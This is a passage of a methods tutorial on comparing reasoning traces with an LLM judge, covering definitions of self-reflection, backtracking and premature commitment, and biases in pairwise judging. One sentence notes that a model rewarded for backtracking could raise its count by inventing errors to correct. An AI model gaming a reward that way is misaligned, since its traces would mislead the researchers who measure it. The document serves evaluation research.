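# Comparing reasoning traces with an LLM judge: measuring self-reflection, backtracking and premature commitment

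## What the judge compares, and when a comparison is the right tool

A reasoning trace is the text a language model writes on its way to an answer. The model restates the problem, tries an approach, sometimes drops it for another, and settles on a result. This can take anywhere from a few sentences on an easy question to nearly ten thousand words on a competition problem. The model picks each word partly at random, so it writes a different trace each time it is given the same problem. Researchers call each sampled attempt a rollout. A rollout contains one trace and usually one answer, though the model sometimes reaches its length limit before answering.

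An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that researchers prompt to evaluate text, most often text that other models wrote. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, define the practice broadly, so that the verdict can be a score, a choice, a label or a sentence. The practice dates from 2023, when Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade chatbot answers and found that its verdicts matched people's fairly well in the aggregate. A judge of reasoning traces mainly assesses how the model worked, for instance whether it went back over its own steps, rather than whether its answer is right.

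### What a score leaves out

The usual measure of a reasoning model is accuracy, the share of problems it gets right. A right answer counts the same whether the model derived it cleanly, guessed it, remembered it from training, or started wrong and caught the mistake.

This becomes a nuisance when developers find that a new training method scores higher than the old one and want to know whether it also changed how much the model checks and revises. *OGLS-SD* (Yang, Wang and Zhang, 2026), for example, reports benchmark gains, then a count of seven marker words and a judge's comparison of traces.

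Their method is a variant of self-distillation, which gives a particular reason to check for these behaviours. The same model serves as teacher and student. The teacher sees the problem and a correct solution, the student sees only the problem, and training moves the student's word choices towards the teacher's. The worry is that the teacher won't hesitate, because it already has the solution, and that the student will learn the same confidence without that knowledge.

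Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* They gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small open reasoning model, 100 mathematics problems that it solved at most half the time, and counted its uses of ten words of doubt, such as "wait", "maybe" and "hmm". The model used 182.5 of these words per response when unaided and 8.8 when its prompt included the full solution. They then trained two copies of the model on 800 responses each, one on the hesitant unaided responses and the other on the short, confident ones. On AIME 2024, a set of thirty competition problems, the first copy scored 51.0% and the second 20.2%, compared with 54.8% before training. Every response in both training sets had a correct answer, so checking only the answers would not have revealed any difference between the sets.

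An earlier paper by much of the same group, *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), has a similar experiment on two other models, whose AIME 2024 accuracy fell from 13.3% to 6.7% and from 16.7% to 3.3%. These drops point the same way but add little evidence. If each model tried each of the thirty problems once, one went from four solved to two and the other from five to one.

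Accuracy does not always fall when a model expresses less doubt. In chemistry, self-distillation reduced the doubt words and still beat ordinary reinforcement learning (training that rewards correct final answers). In mathematics it reduced them and scores dropped. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to variety: the chemistry set has six main types of problem, while the mathematics set has about 14,000 distinct problems and the tests used new ones. They also penalised the ten words directly during reinforcement learning, and performance fell, though by less than under self-distillation. This is decent evidence that expressing doubt helps in mathematics, but it doesn't show that more doubt is better everywhere. A team with a new method cannot tell from its accuracy figures whether checking went up or down, so somebody has to look at the traces.

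### One pair of traces, four instruments

A shop cuts a price by 20%, then raises the reduced price by 20%, and the final price is $48. What was the original price? Here are two invented traces for this problem, far shorter than real ones.

> Trace A: The price drops 20% and then rises 20%. Wait, might those cancel? Hmm, let me double-check. Minus 20, plus 20, that makes zero. Yes, they cancel. The original price was $48.

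> Trace B: The drop and the rise cancel, so the original price was $48. I'll check that. 48 less 20% is 38.40, and 38.40 plus 20% is 46.08, but the final price should be 48, so they do not cancel. The two steps multiply the price by 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96, so the original price was 48 / 0.96 = $50.

Traces A and B start with the same mistaken claim. In B the claim is tested on actual numbers and withdrawn, but in A it is repeated after a check is announced.

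The simplest method is to count marker words. On the list that Kim and colleagues used, A gets four points ("wait", "might", "hmm" and the "check" in "double-check") and B gets none, so the count ranks this pair in the wrong order. The choice of list also matters. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) reproduces the ten words that DeepSeek's researchers counted, and only "wait" and "check" appear on both lists. DeepSeek's list includes "but", which gives B one point and A two. Other published lists in the same paper have seven, 17 and 35 entries, and one list of doubt words omits "wait".

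Even a good word list can't show what role a word plays in a trace. *Oops, Wait* (2026) separates a "wait" that comes before the probability of the answer jumps, when the model is still reconsidering, from one that comes after, when it mostly rechecks or restates a result it already has. Counts also rise with problem difficulty, as *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026) found across several model families, and with response length. The twentyfold fall from 182.5 doubt words per response to 8.8 partly reflects shorter responses, which went from about 13,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to about 1,900. Per thousand tokens, the fall is threefold, from 14 to a little under 5. Still, counting takes almost no compute, gives the same result every time, and can cover every rollout of a training run. It may be enough for detecting big shifts. When Kim and colleagues had GPT-5.4 count expressions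 of doubt in any wording, the overall pattern was the same, with 21.4 per response before training, 24.4 after reinforcement learning, and 9.2 after self-distillation.

Labelling each sentence gives a finer measurement. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, had GPT-4o sort sentences into six categories, including deduction, example testing, uncertainty and backtracking. Across 100 tasks, five reasoning models had larger fractions of backtracking and uncertainty sentences than five ordinary models did. Labels would work well on the pair above, because B's second sentence is example testing and its third is backtracking, while A has two sentences of uncertainty and no backtracking. Labels also show where a behaviour occurs, which no other instrument here does. But they don't measure how much a sentence matters.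 The sentence that rescued trace B is one of six, so it counts the same as an idle "let me see" would. The fractions also depend on everything else in the trace, so a model that pads its deductions appears to backtrack less.

The judge can instead score a whole trace. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) scores traces about chess positions from 1 to 5 on four dimensions. *DialToM* (2026) uses a scale from 0 to 2, and on one of its items a trace scores 0 if it stops as soon as it has a plausible option. Because each score stands alone, a researcher can average scores, follow them over time, or add a third model later. The weakness is the scale, since it can be hard to decide whether a trace is a 2 or a 3 for self-reflection. The three judges in the chess study differed in calibration and in sensitivity on each dimension, so a 3 from one may not mean the same as a 3 from another.

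The last method is pairwise comparison, in which the judge reads both traces and names the one that shows more of the behaviour. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) compares two correct traces on one dimension at a time, then uses a final prompt to combine the verdicts. In the shop problem, the judge should pick B. However, a comparison shows only which trace has more of the behaviour, not how much more, and the judge can still pick a winner when neither trace checks anything.

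### The case for comparing

A judge needs a stable idea of what a 3 looks like to score a trace 3 out of 5, but it needs only traces A and B to say that B does more checking than A. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) traces this idea in psychological measurement to Thurstone's 1927 law of comparative judgment. The paper also cites an experiment by Raina and Gales on the difficulty of 658 reading questions, in which a language model's comparisons reached a rank correlation of 0.40, against 0.18 for absolute estimates.

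Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, shows where the scores go wrong. GPT-5 had a scale from 0 to 100 and used only about twenty values on it. Over 7,000 pairs of chatbot answers its scores tied 59.8% of the time, while direct comparison tied 3.9% of the time. If a tie counts as half right, agreement with the reference labels went from 60.5% to 80.6%. One might suspect that GPT-5 was simply guessing on the pairs it had tied before. It wasn't. There were 3,662 tied pairs on which the reference labels did have a preference, and on those the comparisons were right 78.5% of the time. (The 7,000 include 500 easy pairs with one deliberately unhelpful answer, which flatters the totals a little.)

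A stronger judge doesn't always fix this. In *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026), the stronger of two judges ranked more accurately than the weaker one but scored less accurately, because its scores clustered at the ends of the scale. The advantage of comparing is not always large. *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (2026) reports an advantage of 2.0 to 5.6 percentage points for a panel of five judges on people's ratings of items in a news dataset.

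These are all judgements of quality, difficulty or taste. The closest example to a question about reasoning behaviour is in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, where Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) had a judge pick which of two responses put more emphasis on a given value, such as social justice. They chose comparison because absolute scores on the same data barely reflected the shifts in emphasis (an R² below 0.03). A change in how much a model checks itself is probably a similar shift, a difference of degree between texts that otherwise look alike.

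### The comparative trap

This sensitivity has a drawback. *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024; published at a workshop in November 2025) argues that direct comparison amplifies a judge's preference for surface features. It gives the analogy of a job interviewer who has to choose between Alice and Bob and may pick Alice because she speaks more fluently. An interviewer who assessed each candidate alone would have noticed that Bob had the technical skills.

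They tested judges on two sets of answer pairs with known human preferences. MT-Bench contains 1,131 human judgements of ordinary chatbot answers. LLMBar-Adversarial contains 319 pairs in which one answer follows the instruction and the other looks better but departs from it. Each judge either scored the two answers separately, with the higher score winning, or compared them directly. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that matched the human preference. The "analyse, then compare" columns show the results for their remedy.

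| Judge | Misleading pairs: score | Misleading pairs: compare | Misleading pairs: analyse, then compare | Ordinary pairs: score | Ordinary pairs: compare | Ordinary pairs: analyse, then compare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4 | 36.1 | 54.2 | 51.6 | 60.7 | 61.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 78.1 | 68.0 | 78.1 | 61.7 | 67.2 | 64.1 |
| GPT-4 | 82.8 | 77.7 | 80.9 | 54.6 | 67.9 | 65.3 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 85.9 | 86.2 | 52.3 | 69.4 | 69.5 |

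Comparison works better on ordinary pairs but does worse on misleading ones, where GPT-3.5 Turbo scored below chance. Jeong and colleagues read the explanations behind 100 wrong verdicts and found that 64 correctly described what was wrong with the bad answer before the judge picked it anyway.

Their remedy, PRePair, has the judge analyse each answer without seeing the other, then compare the two using both analyses. Keeping the other answer out of view seems to be what helps, at least for the weaker judges. When GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote separate analyses with both answers in front of it, accuracy on the misleading pairs was only 37.6%, and the standard instruction to explain before deciding made all four judges in the table slightly worse. PRePair needs two extra calls to the judge per pair, though researchers can reuse an analysis when the same text appears in another pair. It also lowers accuracy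 on ordinary pairs by two or three points for GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini.

This problem may be smaller with judges in 2026, which are much stronger than GPT-4o. On misleading pairs, the gap between scoring and comparing shrinks from 16 points for the weakest judge in the table to 2 for the strongest, and the remedy makes almost no difference for GPT-4o. But these are only four models from one company, so they are weak evidence of a trend.

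*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) found the same weakness. After a judge had stated a preference between two answers, another model rewrote the losing one in a more assertive, wordier or more flattering style, with instructions to leave the content alone. The preference flipped in about 35% of cases when the judge compared the answers and 9% when it scored each one separately. On pairs of equal quality, the study's four judges declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of comparisons but gave identical scores 85% to 93% of the time. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two small OpenAI models similarly kept naming winners between answers that they scored less than half a point apart out of ten.

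Some of that steadiness in scoring comes from the coarseness of the scale. When most pairs get the same number, a superficial change is unlikely to affect the scores, but a small real difference will also be missed. Coarseness can't be the whole explanation, though, because Tripathi and colleagues also tested pairs with a real difference, in which one answer broke its formatting instructions. Rewriting the bad answer assertively made the comparisons much less accurate but left the scores about as accurate as before.

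Neither study used reasoning traces, which are full of wording that could mislead a judge. Trace A sounds careful because it says "wait" and "double-check". A judge that sees both traces together and is asked about self-reflection could easily reward those words and overlook the one line of arithmetic in trace B that did the checking. Analyzing each trace separately should help, because a judge that accurately listed what trace A checked would find nothing to list.

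### Choosing an instrument

The right method depends on the claim a researcher wants to make. A claim about words, such as "the new model uses 'wait' half as often", calls for counting words and dividing by trace length. A claim about where in a trace something happens, or how much of the trace it takes up, calls for labeling sentences. A claim about the level of a behavior, or about a dozen models that nobody wants to compare in pairs, calls for scoring each trace on its own, using a scale with a written definition for each point.

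Pairwise comparison is the right tool for testing whether one method's traces show more checking than another's on the same problems. The judge should analyse each trace alone before comparing the two. If the methods also differ in tone, as a self-distilled model and its rival very likely will, the judge should also score a sample of the same traces individually. These scores are coarse, so a tie doesn't undermine the pairwise result. But a clearly higher score for the method that lost the comparison suggests that the comparison measured tone rather than checking.

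## Defining self-reflection, backtracking and premature commitment

Without a definition of self-reflection, an LLM judge may well choose the trace that contains more instances of "wait". In everyday terms, self-reflection means examining earlier steps or assumptions in the same trace. Backtracking means withdrawing a step or approach and taking another, and premature commitment means settling on a conclusion or set-up before checking what it depends on. Researchers who agree on these meanings still disagree about which sentences count as examples of each behaviour.

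### Backtracking

Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026), in *CEDAR-GRPO*, trained four small models to reason from evidence to the best explanation, then had Gemini 3 Flash count several behaviours in one model's traces. They define backtracking as explicitly identifying an error or flaw in the reasoning and changing direction. This includes admitting an error, pausing to start again, changing strategy midway, and noticing a missed detail. It excludes comparing two valid paths, using "however" for a contrast without admitting an error, and choosing the final answer. They count comparisons of valid paths separately, as "branchiness", to distinguish exploration from correction. For every instance, the judge must copy out a short quotation and explain the revision, which makes the counts easy to audit.

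The exclusions are the best part of this definition, but the examples of what counts are looser than the definition itself. One example, "Hold on, let me re-read the problem", neither identifies an error nor changes direction, and a model could write it before every answer. Salimi and colleagues saw a similar risk and kept backtracking out of the training reward, because a model could raise its backtracking count by inventing errors to correct.

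*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) uses a separate rubric for each of three fields. In competition mathematics, backtracking includes abrupt changes of method, corrections of earlier calculations or assumptions, and new attempts after a failed one, but not minor arithmetic corrections. In graduate-level science, it includes fixing a constant, a formula or a sign, and switching theoretical frameworks after a contradiction. In law-school logic puzzles, it includes abandoning an answer choice or realising that the question asked for the *least* likely option, but the trace must clearly discard its previous line of reasoning.

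So a corrected sign counts in science, while a similar correction in mathematics might not. This is defensible, since a wrong sign can change the physical meaning of a formula. But the same count per trace then measures somewhat different things in the two fields. Pairwise comparison avoids most of this problem because both traces in a pair answer the same question and are judged by the same rubric.

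The hardest distinction to draw is between a correction and a change of strategy. Suppose the problem is to count the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 2 or 3. Here are three invented passages.

> Correction: 50 are even and 33 are multiples of 3, which makes 83. But 6 is in both groups, so I've counted some numbers twice. There are 16 multiples of 6, so the answer is 83 − 16 = 67.

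> Switch: 50 are even, 33 are multiples of 3, and some are both. Alternatively, I could count in blocks of six. Each block has four that work, so 16 blocks give 64, and 98, 99 and 100 bring the total to 67.

> I could list them all, use a formula, go in blocks of six, or count the ones that don't work and subtract.

"Correction" is backtracking under any definition. "Switch" is harder to classify, because the first approach wasn't wrong and nothing in the trace suggests it was. Salimi and colleagues' rules could support either answer, since they count a change of strategy midway but not a comparison of two valid paths. Roytburg and colleagues' mathematics rubric would probably count it, because "Alternatively" is on its list of revision words.

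One workable test is whether the trace drops something it relied on earlier and shows what was wrong with it. "Correction" passes this test, but "Switch" fails. A team that cares about flexibility as well as error-catching can measure switching as a separate dimension.

Cases like "Menu" troubled Roytburg and colleagues' annotators, who wondered whether four suggestions in a row count as four backtracks, one or none. By the test above, they count as none, because the trace hasn't started on any of them. The annotators and the judge agreed much less about exact counts than about which traces backtracked more, which is another reason to compare traces.

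### Self-reflection

The border here runs between a real check and a ritual one. Each of these passages follows the answer 67.

> Ritual: Let me verify that. Everything is consistent, so the answer is 67.

> Repeat: Let me verify that. 50 + 33 = 83, and 83 − 16 = 67. Yes.

> In the small case of numbers up to 12, the same method gives 6 + 4 − 2 = 8, and the list 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 9, 10, 12 does have eight numbers.

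The most useful published distinction comes from *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026), which gave models everyday disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Gemini 2.5 Flash then labelled 9,819 traces from three reasoning models. Verification here means that the model actively tests its own reasoning in the trace, for instance by building the best case for the person it ends up blaming. It is strong if it could plausibly have changed the verdict and weak otherwise. Hedging with "maybe" doesn't count, and neither does "considering" the other side only to criticise it.

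Some verification appeared in 85% or 86% of each model's traces, so the three models look the same unless strong verification is separated from weak. Strong verification appeared in 50.0% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces, 21.5% of DeepSeek-R1's and 14.0% of QwQ-32B's. These percentages need some caution because they come from the study's appendix, where 85.6% of all traces contain verification, while the main text gives 45.8% and the discrepancy is unexplained. The contrast between the models is probably more reliable than the totals.

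In mathematics, the same idea means asking whether the check could have come out differently. "Ritual" could not have. "Repeat" could have caught an arithmetic slip, but it would have missed a forgotten overlap because it reuses the same set-up. "Small case" would have caught the forgotten overlap, since 6 + 4 is 10 and the list has eight numbers, but not a slip in the last subtraction. A definition should count both "Repeat" and "Small case" as real checks, and should specify whether a check by a new method ranks above a repetition.

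A rule for identifying self-reflection can easily accept a less informative check and miss a more informative one. In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 pick out the reflective steps in traces and then sort them into "rethinks", which change the strategy, and "rechecks", which test an earlier result. To pick out reflective steps, GPT-5 was told to look for explicit language about the model's own reasoning, such as "I should check". "Ritual" has that language and "Small case" doesn't, so the rule could miss the most informative check of the three.

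The instructions for sorting checks are much stricter. A check is successful only if it replaced a wrong result with a right one, so recomputing a correct 70 and getting 70 again is "unsuccessful". This makes sense for Long and colleagues' purpose, which was to find out how often checks repair errors, but it would be a mistake to define self-reflection this way. A trace that got everything right and confirmed it would score lower on self-reflection than a sloppier trace that repaired an error, and self-reflection would mean only backtracking.

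### Premature commitment

van Nuenen and Sachdeva also give the most concrete definition of committing too early. The judge skips any opening summary of the dispute, divides the remaining analysis into thirds, and looks for a verdict direction in the first third, before the trace has weighed both sides. Calling one person "selfish" or "entitled" straight away is a sign of this, as is a rhetorical question that presupposes blame. The judge must quote the first sentence of real analysis and the first sentence that takes a stance. By this definition 58.3% of traces committed early, from 51.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 68.4% for QwQ-32B.

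The rule about summaries matters a great deal, because a rate of early commitment is hard to interpret without knowing where in the text measurement starts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also tried a simpler measure, based on the first phrase that took a stance. By this measure, 8.9% of traces committed early when the cut-off was 15% of the whole text, and 58.2% did when it was one third of the analysis, excluding the summary. Both the cut-off and the starting point changed, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

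Position is only half of the definition. Suppose the question is whether 51 is prime.

> Earned: 5 + 1 = 6, so 3 divides 51. It isn't prime.

> Premature: 51 is odd and doesn't end in 5, so it's prime.

> Late: A prime has exactly two divisors. 51 is a fairly small number. Hmm, it could go either way. It does look prime, though, so I'll say prime.

"Earned" commits almost at once, which is justified because one test is enough to establish its conclusion. "Premature" commits just as fast without trying 3. "Late" stays undecided for most of its length, then commits without having checked anything. A rule based only on where the trace commits would fault "Earned" and pass "Late". The judge needs to determine what the conclusion depends on and whether the trace had checked that by the time it committed.

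The judge also has to decide whether a commitment is premature without knowing whether the answer is correct. If a trace opened with "51 isn't prime" without giving a reason, the conclusion would be right but the commitment would still be premature. A judge that knows the answer may label a correct hunch as confidence and a wrong one as haste. In the moral study, the judge's prompt included the final verdict. The human annotators who checked the early-commitment labels were better protected from this bias, because they saw only the opening summary and the first third of the analysis.

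Premature commitment overlaps with backtracking. Trace B in the shop problem made a hasty claim, then tested and withdrew it. Under the one-third rule, an early stance counts as premature whatever happens later, so trace B would get credit for withdrawing the claim and a penalty for having made it. Most corrections start with a hasty step, so the two dimensions would partly cancel out. The simplest fix is to call a commitment premature only if the trace never goes back to check it.

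### Is more of a behaviour better?

Even a perfect definition only lets us identify the behaviour. The evidence is mixed on whether a training method that produces more of it improves the model.

*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) defines reflection as everything in a reasoning trace after the first candidate answer. A language model marked each candidate answer in 3,427 rollouts from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. More than 90% of the reflections left the answer unchanged, and usually less than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection took up 16.8% to 47.8% of tokens, depending on the model, and added 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points of accuracy.

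Long and colleagues found a similar pattern in the reasoning before any final answer. Across four models and four mathematics benchmarks, reflective steps often made up around a third of all steps, and roughly 85% to 95% of rechecks only confirmed what the trace already had. A human expert also labelled a sample of 1,000 reflective steps. Of the 482 that were rechecks, 54 (11%) corrected something. Both studies also found more reflection on the easier problems, where there are presumably fewer errors to catch.

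These figures are a little less damning than they look. A check on a correct result can only confirm it, so a high rate of confirmation partly reflects models that are usually right. But the confirmations also include failures, where a check accepted a wrong answer. Stronger evidence of waste comes from removing checks. Long and colleagues built a system that interrupts a recheck when similar ones in the past had found nothing, and it saved up to 20.3% of tokens without losing accuracy. Kang and colleagues stopped traces early once a few candidate answers had appeared. This saved 24.5% of tokens but lowered accuracy by up to 2.9 points, so some checks are evidently worth keeping.

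Wrong traces can also contain a lot of checking. In *The Tell-Tale Trace*, Sourav and Balwani (2026) studied logic problems in which a model must decide whether any assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause of a formula. They paired wrong and correct traces for the same problem and prompt, and used fixed text patterns to classify sentences by role. In 105 pairs with a satisfiable formula, verification made up 61% of the sentences in Llama3-8B's wrong traces and 49% in Qwen3-14B's correct ones. Statements of the answer also began sooner in the wrong traces.

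However, this might just be how Llama models write. When Sourav and Balwani compared wrong traces from Llama3-8B with correct ones from the larger Llama3-70B, the gap in verification slightly reversed, at 61% and 64%. Backtracking was still more common in the wrong traces (4% of sentences against 1%), but that doesn't make it harmful, because a model that has gone wrong has more steps to retract.

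Their experiment on unsatisfiable formulas is more informative. No assignment satisfies these formulas, and the model has to show this. Llama3-70B mostly claimed to have found a satisfying assignment, and its wrong traces were devoted to checking candidate assignments. It corrected 6 of 52 such errors when asked to try again carefully, and 44 when told to split the problem into cases and look for contradictions. The second prompt was also longer and more detailed, which may explain part of the difference, but a different kind of checking seems to have helped much more than additional care.

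In the moral study, models gave the same verdict under all three versions of the prompt on 37.9% of the dilemmas where they verified every time, compared with 76.2% of those where they never verified. Different models tended to verify on the same dilemmas, so it is more likely that unclear dilemmas lead to both verification and inconsistent verdicts than that verification makes verdicts inconsistent.

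There is decent evidence, however, that traces full of reflection make good training data. Kang and colleagues built six datasets by cutting correct rollouts off after the first, second, and up to the sixth candidate answer, then trained two small models on each. Every dataset had 28 million tokens, so the one with the most reflection covered only about half as many problems as the one with the least, yet models trained on it were 4.05 points more accurate on average. Surprisingly, 3.75 of those points came from better first answers and only 0.3 from later corrections. Kang and colleagues suspect that reflective rollouts expose the model to several ways of solving the same problem. This fits the self-distillation results in the previous section, where training on hesitant responses preserved far more accuracy than training on confident ones.

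Salimi and colleagues' results give only limited support to the idea that backtracking itself improves accuracy. Their training raised backtracking from 0.69 to 1.09 instances per trace in the model they analysed, and accuracy rose too. But accuracy improved on all ten tasks where they counted backtracking, while backtracking increased on only five of them.

| Task | Backtracks per trace, before and after | Accuracy (%), before and after |
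|---|---|---|
| Finding a missing logical fact | 1.0 → 2.3 | 31.5 → 35.5 |
| Tracking objects in a story | 0.8 → 1.9 | 38.4 → 49.6 |
| Solving murder mysteries | 0.9 → 0.9 | 26.4 → 57.2 |
| Labelling emotions | 0.5 → 0.2 | 30.0 → 35.5 |

The largest gain in accuracy came with no change in backtracking. Object tracking offers the strongest evidence that backtracking helps, since accuracy and backtracking both rose sharply, but the training also changed several other behaviours.

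### Who decides what is desirable

A judge will mark "Correction" down for its detour through 83 when picking the more efficient trace and up when picking the more reflective one, and both judgments are correct.

Roytburg and colleagues took the first view and ranked models higher for backtracking less, reasoning that reversals make a trace harder to follow. They also measured usefulness by how often weaker models could reach the right answer from part of a trace, and the two rankings did not match. QwQ-32B backtracked the most of the twelve models and came fourth in usefulness, while Gemma-3-12B backtracked the least and came seventh. Longer traces tend to do better on the usefulness measure, so this isn't proof that backtracking helps weaker models, but it does suggest that backtracking hurts them less than one might assume.

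The designer therefore has to decide whether more or less of a behaviour is desirable, and should justify that choice for each task. On hard competition problems, where first attempts often fail, there is a reasonable case for wanting more backtracking. On routine arithmetic, backtracking mostly wastes tokens. In an impossibility proof, the desirable behaviour is a search for contradictions, and a general count of checks could easily mislead. These arguments belong in the write-up. The definition given to the judge should describe the behaviour and leave out words like "good" and "careful", which encourage it to score traces by overall preference.

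### A template for a definition

A usable definition describes the behaviour in one sentence, specifies the evidence that the judge must be able to quote, lists the exclusions, and gives one borderline example with a ruling on whether it counts. The exclusions and the example need rewriting for each field. This version is for mathematics problems.

| | Self-reflection | Backtracking | Premature commitment |
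|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | The trace examines its own earlier steps or assumptions. | The trace withdraws a step or approach and takes another. | The trace settles on a conclusion or set-up before checking what it depends on. |
| Evidence required | The earlier claim, and a test of it that could have come out differently | The withdrawn step, what was wrong with it, and what replaced it | The sentence that settles the matter, and the unchecked claim it rests on |
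| Exclusions | Announcing a check without doing one; hedging; restating the answer | Listing options; comparing two valid methods; "but" or "however" without a withdrawal | Early conclusions with sufficient support; guesses that the trace later tests; restating the problem |
| Borderline example | "Let me verify: 83 − 16 = 67. Yes." This counts, but less than a check by a new route. | "Alternatively, I could go in blocks of six." This doesn't count, because the trace found no fault with the first method. | "51 isn't prime, it just doesn't look it." This counts, although the conclusion is right. |

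## Writing balanced questions and reversing the answers about faults

After defining a behaviour, a team has to turn the definition into a question that a judge can answer with "A", "B" or "tie". It also has to decide how many questions to ask about merits and how many about faults, and whether the judge should answer them all at once. Yang and colleagues printed their whole prompt for GPT-5.5, so their comparison is a useful example.

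### The OGLS-SD comparison

The comparison is between two ways of training the same small Qwen3 models. The older one is on-policy self-distillation (OPSD), the teacher-and-student method from the first section. The teacher follows the student's attempt and gives probabilities for each next word. Showing it a correct solution roughly halved the probability it gave to "wait". The new method, OGLS-SD, also shows the teacher wrong attempts, and guides the student by the difference between the teacher's probabilities in the two cases. Changes that come from showing the teacher any attempt, right or wrong, should then cancel out. When Yang and colleagues tried this contrast on an untrained model, the probability of "wait" stayed about the same.

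To compare the traces, they sampled eight rollouts from each trained model on each of the thirty AIME 2024 problems. GPT-5.5 read pairs of traces, one from each method, labelled "Trajectory A" and "Trajectory B". The prompt included the problem, the correct answer, and an instruction to compare only the reasoning and ignore whether the final answers were right. For each pair, the judge filled in one JSON object (a structured list of labelled values) with answers to five questions and then a brief reason.

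| Which trace... | Description in the prompt | Who gets the point |
|---|---|---|
| shows stronger self-reflection? | Examining its own reasoning, for instance by checking a step, questioning an assumption or backtracking | The trace named |
| shows more revision or backtracking? | Explicit revision, correction, backtracking, or validation after reconsidering | The trace named |
| better avoids overconfident pattern mismatch? | The fault is committing confidently to a pattern, set-up or conclusion without enough checking, and never properly revising it | The trace named |
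| shows more confident continuation? | Advancing conclusions in a certain tone without meaningful checking | The other trace |
| shows more premature commitment? | Committing to conclusions before checking assumptions, edge cases or who plays which role | The other trace |

Yang and colleagues asked about both merits and faults to discourage the judge from choosing the same trace for every question. They then reversed the answers to the last two questions, which were about faults, so that a higher figure always means better reasoning. OGLS-SD scored higher across the five questions. The judge, GPT-5.5, picked OGLS-SD's traces more often for self-reflection and backtracking, and less often for confident continuation and premature commitment.

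Yang and colleagues leave out several details that a reader would need. They don't say whether they matched the eight rollouts of one model one-to-one with the eight of the other, which gives 240 comparisons, or compared every combination, which gives 1,920. They also don't say whether they randomised which method came first, how they counted ties, or whether anyone checked the verdicts by hand. It is unclear whether the traces came from the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the 4-billion-parameter model, or both.

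The judged traces also differ from the traces used to measure accuracy. On the benchmarks, the models could write up to 38,912 tokens. For the judge, Yang and colleagues turned off the models' thinking mode and capped each trace at 8,192 tokens, to match the training conditions. The comparison therefore covers only fairly short answers, and the models may check themselves more often or less often when they can write nearly five times as much.

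Two parts of the prompt look unwise. It includes the correct answer, which can bias the verdict on premature commitment even if the judge is instructed to ignore correctness (see the previous section). It also uses a phrase about roles, both in the definition of overconfident mismatch and in the question about premature commitment. In the paper's one worked case, a game problem, the OPSD trace mixes up Alice and Bob, while the OGLS-SD trace goes back and checks who is who. If Yang and colleagues wrote the questions after reading traces like these, they pointed the judge towards a mistake they already knew the older method made. A team can avoid this suspicion by drafting its questions on problems it won't use in the comparison.

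### Reversed scoring

The trace that the judge names gets the point when the question is about a merit, but the other trace gets it when the question is about a fault. Ties are scored as ties on both kinds of question.

When a question asks about a fault, a method's reversed score is the share of pairs in which the judge named the other method. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs and names method X as more premature in 40, method Y in 30, and neither in 30. X's reversed score is 30%. Subtracting X's 40% from 100% would give 60%, which is wrong because it counts the 30 ties in X's favor.

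| Calculation | Method X | Method Y | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% minus the share named | 60% | 70% | 130% |
| Credit the other trace, report ties separately | 30% | 40% | 70%, plus 30% ties |
| Credit the other trace, split ties equally | 45% | 55% | 100% |

The judge found X more premature than Y, yet the shortcut puts X well above the 50% line. It also puts Y above the line, so computing both methods' scores exposes the mistake, because they add up to more than 100%. Subtraction is safe only after the ties have been split, since the two shares then add up to exactly 100%. Yang and colleagues say their reversed figures show how often a method "is judged to avoid" the behaviour, which fits either calculation. With many ties, the two calculations could differ enough to matter.

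The opposite mistake is to forget to reverse the answers, or to reverse them for the wrong question. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) describe this kind of error in *JudgeSense*. They built a benchmark to measure whether judges change their verdicts when the instructions are reworded, and had to withdraw the first version. One of its templates reversed a question, so judges seemed to contradict themselves when they were answering correctly. The same version always put the correct candidate first, so a judge that answered "A" every time would have received a perfect score. The rebuilt benchmark had further defects, and Bellibatlu and colleagues remark that each had passed every check not designed specifically to find it.

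Their remedy is an automatic audit of the finished prompts. Among other things, it checks that no template asks the inverted question and that no answer word stands for opposite conclusions in different templates. A comparison that deliberately reverses some questions can't ban inverted ones, but it can store each question's direction next to its text and have the scoring script read it from there. Running the script on made-up judges before paying for a real one also helps. A judge that always answers "A" should give each method 50% on every question if the order of the traces is balanced. A judge that picks the new method for every merit and the old one for every fault should give the new method 100% on every question. If either result differs, the error is in the script or the layout of the pairs.

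### Same-slot answering

Mixing questions about merits and faults is an old idea from questionnaires. A survey about anxiety might contain both "I worry a lot" and "I am usually calm", with the second statement scored backwards. Someone who agrees with everything then lands in the middle of the scale instead of appearing anxious. Psychologists call the statements scored backwards reverse-keyed items, and use them to counter acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with any statement.

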